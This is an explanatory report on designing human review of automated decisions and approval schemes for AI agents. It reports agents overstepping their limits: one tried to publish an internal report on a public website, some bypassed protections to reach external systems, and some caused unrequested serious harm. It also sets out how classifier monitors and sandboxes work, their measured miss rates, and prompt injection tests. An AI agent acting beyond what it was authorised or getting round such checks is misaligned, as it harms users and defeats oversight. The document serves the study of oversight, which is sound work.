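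A reviewer should also be able to decide the case without the software, because otherwise they have nothing to compare its proposal with. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes testing this regularly with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, and scheduling practice without the software so that reviewers keep their skills. These proposals concern software security and nobody has tested them as a whole, but the shop can easily copy the idea. If a reviewer does badly without the software's proposal, they need training or a different job. If they do well without it but badly with it, the shop should change how it presents the proposal.

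Reviewers' training should include cases the software got wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training were less prone to automation bias. Even a simple warning may help. In the experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts doing a simulated medical task picked up less of an AI's bias after being told that the AI could be wrong.

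### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers need the original records as well as the software's summary, and the order on the screen matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with product information, AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when shown before customer reviews than after them. The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. A refund screen should therefore show the customer's message, the photograph and the delivery record first, with the software's reasoning below them. The screen has failed if the logs show that reviewers approve refusals without opening the records.

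Explaining a system's recommendation can make a reviewer's decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Similarly, a refund reviewer can accept a wrong refusal because the reason given for it is plausible.

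*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. This fits the success of the court assistant that linked each answer to passages in the case file. The refund reviewer can't check an explanation like "unusual claim pattern", but can check "the courier's photograph shows an undamaged box" by opening the photograph, which takes seconds. Explanations also take time to read. In *Less or More* (2025), people took longer to act on recommendations that came with an explanation, although structured explanations slowed them less than unstructured ones.

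The shop can test its own explanations by hiding them in a random half of the seeded cases. If reviewers catch fewer errors when they see the explanations, the shop should remove them.

The evidence on confidence scores is mixed too. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a calibrated estimate helped people who decided every case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found no significant benefit when people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals with the help of a simulated AI. Participants who also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain made no better decisions than those who saw only its suggestion and an explanation.

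The EDPS recommends showing confidence scores. An organisation that does so should first calibrate them, then check how reviewers handle wrong decisions with high scores. A reviewer who has learned that a high score usually means a correct decision will probably check those cases least. Some of the seeded errors should therefore have high scores. If reviewers catch a much smaller share of these than of the other seeded errors, that suggests the display does harm.

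### When the reviewer sees the proposal

Most approval screens show the proposal at once. The main alternative is cognitive forcing, designing the process so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. Participants either decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The results of the three versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It covers 199 people, who used an AI that was wrong on a quarter of the meals.

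| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

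Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals stayed about the same. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient in about 67% of meals with forcing and 72% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points in a queue where only 4% of proposals are wrong. Forcing is therefore a better choice for a queue of selected, riskier cases than for every refund.

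Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the difference in how much they wanted to use the system could be due to chance. Satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a design works, because the more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The benefit of forcing was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

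*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) timed decisions under a related design, in which the software helps people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. Decisions took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If a first judgement adds 20 seconds to the shop's ten-minute reviews, it costs about 10p per case. If it instead lengthens reviews by the same proportion as in the experiment, each one costs about £5 instead of £3, and the review threshold at a 60% catch rate rises from 3.3% to 5.0%.

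People who first judge a case correctly may change their answer after seeing a wrong proposal. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, and a fictitious AI contradicted the evidence in one of them. In that case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But when asked to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, only 43% of those who had judged first gave the correct answer, compared with 34% of those who had seen the assessment from the start. This last difference could be due to chance.

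Seeing the AI's assessment first also helped when the AI was right. In the two cases where it was, 63% of those who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. An organisation that asks reviewers for their own judgement first should therefore save that judgement and have a third person settle any disagreement with the software. If reviewers can overwrite their first answer, much of the benefit of asking for it may disappear.

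Other ways of forcing reviewers to think have failed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to answer questions about the AI's assumptions or about what would happen if a step failed. In direct comparisons, none of these groups was significantly more accurate than people who just clicked "Proceed". The group asked about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy but the lowest after adjustment for differences between participants, so the experiment gives no good reason to adopt that question. The questions appeared after participants had read the draft,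 so the experiment tested reflection afterwards rather than independent judgement.

Delay can also lead people to decide without the software's help. In 134 of 408 decisions in the time-critical medical scenarios of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants answered before the recommendation appeared.

On this evidence, it makes sense to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the software's proposal when errors are serious or common among the selected cases, the reviewer can decide unaided and there is time. For other cases, the shop can do this in a random tenth of reviews, only to measure how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the proposal. If reviewers switch to the software's answer nearly every time they disagree with it, or enter the same first judgement in every case, the procedure has become a formality.

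### How long the reviewer has

The time a review needs depends on the judgement involved. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Social media moderators often have only seconds to judge whether a post is harmful.

The shop can set a realistic time allowance by timing competent employees while they decide a sample of refunds properly, including opening every relevant record. If each refund takes ten minutes, a target of 100 reviews in an eight-hour day allows less than half the time needed. If there is no time for a proper review, as with an urgent storm warning, an approval click adds nothing. Ghanem would let the system act within limits that a responsible person has set in advance, provided the action is easy to reverse.

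If reviews get shorter as the queue gets longer, that is a sign that the review process is failing. Long reviews are only weak evidence that it is working, because a case may stay open on the screen while the reviewer is away. Review times are more useful alongside a log of which records the reviewer opened.

### What the reviewer may do

A reviewer needs the power to change a proposal, ask for missing information, pass a case to someone else and have the system stopped when the same fault keeps appearing. Many reviewers have these powers on paper, but they can be hard to use. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Heavy workloads and unclear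 guidance also made overriding the algorithm harder.

Speed targets can have the same effect as a ban. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees issued debt notices without a proper review. According to the EDPS, this was partly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Small differences in effort matter too. If a refund reviewer can approve with one click but has to write three sentences to reject, approval is the easier way to meet a target. The shop should ask for a short reason in both cases, or in neither.

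Authority alone does not ensure that reviewers will protect the people affected. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. If the shop wants its reviewer to correct wrongful refusals, it has to tell the reviewer so and count those refusals separately.

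Encouraging people to override the software can backfire as well. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with more reason to worry about how they looked to others followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, yet replaced its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. A manager who praises staff for overriding the software may get similar results. Bonuses and appraisals should depend on whether a later audit finds the decisions right, not on speed or the number of overrides. If supervisors routinely reverse overrides that auditors consider correct, the reviewer has no real authority.

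#### Who gets the blame

An organisation can also use its reviewer as someone to blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues report that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified them for most of that time, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. After 19 minutes with nothing to do, the driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone. She bore the criminal and civil liability. An attentive driver might have braked in time, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber had built a system that relied on her unbroken attention and warned her too late to help.

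Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of such arrangements into five categories: the machine, the process, the interface, the human and outside circumstances. These can serve as a checklist after an incident. For a customer whose claim the shop wrongly refused, the questions might be:

| Possible source of the error | Question |
|---|---|
| Software | Did it fail to retrieve the photograph, or misread it? |
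| Process | Did the reviewer have enough time and the power to change the decision? |
| Screen | Could the reviewer see that a photograph was missing? |
| Reviewer | Did they ignore evidence that was in front of them? |
| Outside pressure | Did a target or a budget push them towards refusal? |

If the photograph never reached the reviewer and nothing on the screen mentioned it, disciplining the reviewer won't prevent the next error. It will also discourage other reviewers from reporting mistakes. Chiodo and colleagues point out that the more often person and software exchange questions and answers, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a failure. The shop should therefore log each exchange as well as the final click.

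### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can work after the first or in parallel. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable when there is time for reflection. It points out that in parallel review neither person knows the other's verdict, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second.

Even two people who never speak to each other may miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Ghanem uses a formula from research on software reliability to describe this for a system and its checker. It works for two reviewers too. If m₁ and m₂ are their chances of missing a particular error, then on average over all errors

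chance that both miss = average m₁ × average m₂ + covariance of m₁ and m₂

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 separately written computer programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

Suppose each of the shop's reviewers catches 30% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of errors, and together they would catch 51%. But suppose the software fails to retrieve the photograph in half of the wrong cases, and each reviewer catches 60% of errors when the photograph is there and none when it is missing. Each reviewer still catches 30% overall, but both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors with a photograph and all of the errors without one. That is 58% of all errors, so together they catch only 42%.

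This difference determines whether a second reviewer is worth paying for. Among the shop's 2,000 riskiest refunds, 300 are wrong, and the first reviewer misses 210 of these. If a second reviewer checks every refund the first one accepted and catches 30% of the remaining errors, the shop gains about £5,300. With photographs missing, the second reviewer catches only 36 errors, or 17%, and the shop loses about £100. Retrieving the photographs would help far more than adding a second reviewer.

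A second reviewer helps most when they have different information from the first, for example because they phone the customer. Software can also do the second check, but Ghanem warns that a model built from similar data to the first may miss the same problems. A simple fixed rule could work better, such as holding every refusal where the customer sent an attachment that the software did not open.

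To check whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the shop can give both the same set of seeded errors. It then divides the share that both miss by the share it would expect both to miss if they were independent. In the example, this is 58 / 49, or about 1.2. A ratio well above 1 means that the second reviewer catches fewer of the errors the first one missed than an independent reviewer would.

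### What to record and measure

For each case, the shop should record the software's proposal and version, any first judgement, the records the reviewer opened, the time taken, the length of the queue and the final decision with its reason. From these records and some additional tests, it can calculate five measures:

| Measure | Warning sign | What it cannot show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded errors | It is low or falling | Whether real errors are harder to spot |
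| Override rate compared with the known error rate | It is far below the error rate | Whether the reviewer changed the right decisions |
| Review time | It is too short to open the records | Whether a long review was careful |
| Queue length | It grows while review times shrink | Whether the decisions are right |
| Results of later audits | Many approved decisions are wrong, or many overturned ones were right | Errors that the auditors miss too |

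Airports already use seeded errors. Their Threat Image Projection software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted the item. The EDPS recommends such checks because people become less vigilant when real errors are rare. The shop can seed wrong proposals from its own past cases. Reviewers should know that it does this, but not which cases are seeded, and the system must stop a seeded decision before it reaches a customer. The shop should keep seeded errors about as rare as real ones.

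Seeded errors can be easier to catch than the software's own errors. To check this, Ghanem divides a reviewer's miss rate on the software's own errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. If reviewers miss 70% of the software's errors but only 35% of those that employees invented, the ratio is 2, and a test that uses the invented errors makes the review look much better than it is.

#### Why a low override rate proves nothing

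An override rate mixes good corrections with bad ones. If the software is wrong with probability p, the reviewer catches a share d of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct decisions, then

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

For the refunds, with p = 4%, d = 30% and f = 2%, the override rate is 3.1%, close to the 4.0% a perfect reviewer would have. But of the 312 changes the real reviewer makes in 10,000 cases, 120 correct an error and 192 introduce one.

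A low override rate can mean that the reviewer approves everything or that the software makes few mistakes. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers could have corrected every error if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of its errors if it was wrong in 20%. The share of errors that reviewers catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. Comparing the two rates can therefore reveal that a review is bad, but it can't confirm that a review is good.

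Later audits provide the missing information. An experienced employee takes a random sample of approved refunds and decides each one again without seeing the earlier outcome. By the figures above, about 2.9% of approved decisions are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about nine errors. The auditor should also check a sample of the refunds that took effect without review, and the overturned decisions, which would reveal the 192 bad changes. Audits come too late for the customers concerned, and the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case.

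### What the shop should do about a 30% catch rate

Suppose the shop places 40 seeded errors in a reviewer's queue over several weeks, and the reviewer catches 12, or 30%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is wide, from about 18% to 45%. At a 30% catch rate, if this reviewer checks all 10,000 refunds, of which 4% are wrong, about 280 of the 400 errors will get through. The review threshold rises from 3.3% at a catch rate of 60% to 6.6% at 30%.

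At a catch rate of 30%, reviewing every refund loses £15,600, while reviewing only the 2,000 riskiest gains £10,300. Reviewing everything loses money and reviewing only the riskiest makes money at any catch rate from 18% to 45%. The shop should stop sending the other 8,000 refunds to the reviewer now, without waiting for a more precise measurement.

It should then look at the 28 errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the photograph was missing from the file in 20 of them. In five, the reviewer never opened it, and in three they looked at it and still agreed with the software. Each group needs a different remedy:

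1. For the 20 cases, the shop repairs the link to the customers' messages and has the system hold any file with a missing attachment.
2. For the five, it puts the photograph at the top of the screen and checks whether a speed target led the reviewer to skip it.
3. For the three, it asks for a judgement before showing the proposal, and adds similar cases to the training.

The first remedy matters most. The reviewer caught 12 of the 20 errors in files that included the photograph. If they do equally well once every file is complete, the catch rate will rise to 60% and the threshold will return to 3.3%. The shop should make this change alone and test again, so that it knows what caused any improvement. Another 40 seeded errors would give it a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, but detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 in each test.

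### When to remove the approval step or stop using the system

If the catch rate stays low after these changes, the shop should remove the approval step for every type of refund where the review costs more than it saves, provided no law requires the step and the shop can correct the errors. It should spend some of the savings on appeals and audits. It must also stop telling customers that a person checks each decision.

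Removing the approval step is the wrong response when the errors do serious harm. If the housing association's reviewers catch only 30% of wrongful eviction notices, releasing the notices without review would let that 30% through too. The association should stop using the software for evictions and have employees decide from the tenant's records until it can show that the software rarely makes such errors or that its reviewers catch nearly all of them. It should also test the employees' decisions.

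Like Green, the EDPS warns against using human review to justify a defective system. The providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to notice unsafe advice, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. Some systems should not be used even with excellent reviewers. The EDPS would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, and a system that breaks the law remains unlawful even when a person approves its output.

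An organisation should decide in advance when it would suspend a system, for example if an audit finds that the error rate has doubled since the last software update. It should name the person who can order the suspension. It should also rehearse the suspension, including how employees will handle the waiting cases. In a drill, the shop may discover that stopping the refund software takes two days because only the supplier can do it.

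## Setting approvals for AI agents that carry out many steps

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out with software tools, for example by searching websites, changing files, sending messages and making payments. This gives a reviewer more to check than a refund or a letter, which is a single output. The ICO's definition, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), also allows for intermediate goals that the agent sets for itself. Nobody has agreed to those goals in advance, so an organisation has to decide what a person should approve, and when.

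Requiring approval for every action rarely works. One task may take 300 actions, so at ten seconds per approval, the agent stops 300 times and an employee spends 50 minutes approving its actions. Actions that look harmless individually can also do damage together. Suppose the housing association's agent opens a tenant's file, looks up a debt adviser's website and fills in the contact form there. Each step is routine, but together they send the tenant's financial details to an outside firm. An employee who gets the three requests separately, with 40 others in between, may well approve them all.

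### Four units of approval

| What the person approves | What they see | Which errors escape |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | One command, message or payment before it takes effect | Harm that comes from a combination of actions; a dangerous action among many routine ones |
| A plan | The intended steps before the agent starts | Mistakes in carrying out the plan; steps the agent adds later |
| A standing permission | Limits on money, data and recipients, set once | Anything that goes wrong within the limits |
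| The finished result | The completed work before anyone uses it | Side effects along the way, such as data already sent or files already deleted |

A plan is short enough to read and shows how the steps fit together, so the employee could notice that the agent intended to contact an outside adviser. But agents improvise when something goes wrong, and someone reviewing the plan can't object to steps that aren't in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead.

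A standing permission saves the most time, but its limits have to cover the total of the agent's actions, because a cap of £100 per payment does not stop an agent from making 50 payments. Approving only the finished result suits work that has no effect until someone accepts it, such as code that waits for a colleague's review. It does not protect against emails the agent sends while it works.

The system must run exactly what the person approved. If the price, recipient or command changes after approval, the agent has to ask again.

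### What a 97% acceptance rate means

The best figures on permission prompts come from programming. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in spring 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's August post gives a figure of 97%. The two figures may not cover the same users or period, so they do not show that acceptance rose.

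Many users now answer far fewer prompts, or none. In the August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

People also seem to move from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more previous sessions did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in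 software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts gradually stop paying attention to them. The rate alone can't prove this because, like a low override rate, it may just mean that most proposals are good. The 3% of prompts that users reject also may not include the dangerous ones.

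Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are capable of objecting. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single action does, and they may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and put a seeded error in each session by replacing one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

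The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so developers at work may do better. But low stakes do not easily explain why the catch rate fell during the session, and that decline is the best evidence here for approval fatigue. Anthropic ran this study while promoting an alternative to manual prompts, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Rules, restricted environments and classifiers

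A simple alternative is a fixed rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions. In the February study, just 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface appeared irreversible, according to jc-aiwiki. At that rate, a task with 300 actions would produce two or three approval requests. However, the average covers very different agents, and one that only sends emails to customers would need approval for every email.

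Many sensible rules are also hard for software to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code in plain language. An automated classifier estimated that the built-in controls covered 16.6% of them, and checks by human annotators suggested that the true share was much lower. A permission rule can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what a file contains rather than where it is.

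A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits what an agent can do, whatever it decides. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox for Codex, the company's programming agent, determines where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files stay protected. Codex works within those limits without asking for approval. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

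Both companies now also use a second AI system to judge actions in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, then a slower check reasons about them to clear false alarms. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

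The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision. It also doesn't see the web pages and files that the agent reads, since these may contain hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

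*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that auto-review, the equivalent in Codex, applies to actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Claw Times reports that, in one internal sample, auto-review checked 720 actions that would otherwise have interrupted a user and rejected seven. In four of these seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped for the user.

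Auto-review approves about 99% of what it sees, so its approval rate is as uninformative as that of human users. Tests with known dangerous actions say more:

| System | Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, spring 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, spring 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
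| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers | 11% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Prompt injection attempts | 0.7% |

These are the developers' own figures, and the tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% is probably the most realistic figure because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

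False alarms also matter because each one interrupts the work. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. If 300 actions in a task reached the classifier, the first filter alone would raise about 25 false alarms, and both stages together would raise about one. However, the two stages together miss more harmful actions than the first filter alone, which missed only 6.6% of the 52 real ones.

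In the test with 1,053 commands, adding a tired human to the classifier would have made almost no difference. The classifier blocked 937 commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943. But Anthropic concedes that its classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

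Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and people who stay with manual approval may do riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

The same caution applies to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with no permission checks, so nearly all the protection in this test came from the models rather than the checks.

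### An agent that books travel

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, for at most £600 in total, for a conference in Lisbon. The agent reads the invitation, checks the calendar, compares offers, fills in the forms and pays, which takes about 200 actions. The invitation gives the opening date as 05/06, meaning 5 June, but the agent reads it as 6 May.

Suppose an AI agent books a conference trip for an employee and gets the date wrong. If the employee has to approve every action, the same wrong date appears in dozens of requests, and the employee has probably stopped reading by then. Approving the plan beforehand doesn't catch the error, because a plan to "find flights for the conference dates, choose a hotel nearby and pay" is written before the agent looks up the dates. A spending limit doesn't stop the booking if the trip's £520 cost is within the limit. The employee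 can see the error in the finished booking, but only after the agent has spent the money.

Combining limits with a single approval works better. The employee gives the agent a payment card that only airlines and hotels can charge, with a total spending limit of £600. The agent can read the invitation and the calendar but not the rest of the mailbox. Within these limits, it searches and compares without asking.

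The agent asks for approval once before it pays, covering the flight and the hotel together, because a wrong date would make both useless. The screen shows the traveller's name, the dates, the airports, the total price and the cancellation terms next to the line in the invitation that gives the date, so the employee can check that they match. If the fare goes up before the payment goes through, the agent asks again.

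Free cancellation covers errors that the employee misses at this point, provided they read the confirmation before the deadline. The agent should always choose it for the hotel if it costs nothing extra. The choice is less clear for the flight. Suppose an ordinary ticket costs £300 and a fully refundable one £330. The refundable ticket saves money on average only if there is more than about a 9% chance that the booking is wrong and the employee notices in time. The chance should be lower than that after a proper check before payment, so the extra £30 makes sense mainly if the employee's plans might change.

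If the agent types the employee's passport number into a fake booking site, cancelling the booking may recover the money, but the site's operators will still have the number. The agent should therefore have no access to the passport number until the employee has approved the airline.

### What regulators ask

UK regulators have started to apply existing data protection law to AI agents. The ICO ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The document it published is not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), but it sets out how the ICO currently interprets the law. The responses will inform guidance due in spring 2027 and the statutory code on automated decisions.

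According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent could do with personal data. It suggests giving each agent a registered owner, a set purpose and set permissions. It accepts that prompts and approval steps during a task add friction, but thinks they may be necessary to keep people informed about what happens to their data.

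For decisions with significant effects, an organisation has to look at the whole chain of steps, because a single human input is not necessarily meaningful involvement. Suppose the housing association's agent adds up the payments, decides which tenants are in arrears, chooses to start eviction proceedings and drafts the notice. An employee who approves only the wording has not taken part in the decision, even though no notice goes out without their approval.

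Permissions can also affect who is legally responsible for personal data. In the ICO's view, a company that sets an agent's permissions and access controls may count as a controller, the organisation responsible for how personal data is used. A user's instruction does not make everything the agent then does with personal data lawful. If the employee in the travel example asks the agent to book a seat for a colleague too, that instruction alone doesn't entitle the agent's supplier to use the colleague's details for anything else.

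The ICO has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and accessed external systems. Its director of technology regulation said in the ICO announcement that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* reports that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents in November 2026 that stresses human supervision.

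The ICO and the UK's competition regulator advise consumers to look for the settings that control when an agent needs their approval, start with the most limited mode, and check whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). This is sensible, but few people are likely to do it for every service they use. In a January 2026 report, the ICO doubted that leaving control to end users would work in all cases, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. Where it doesn't, the responsibility may fall on suppliers. Their default settings matter a lot for people who never change them. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen something else.
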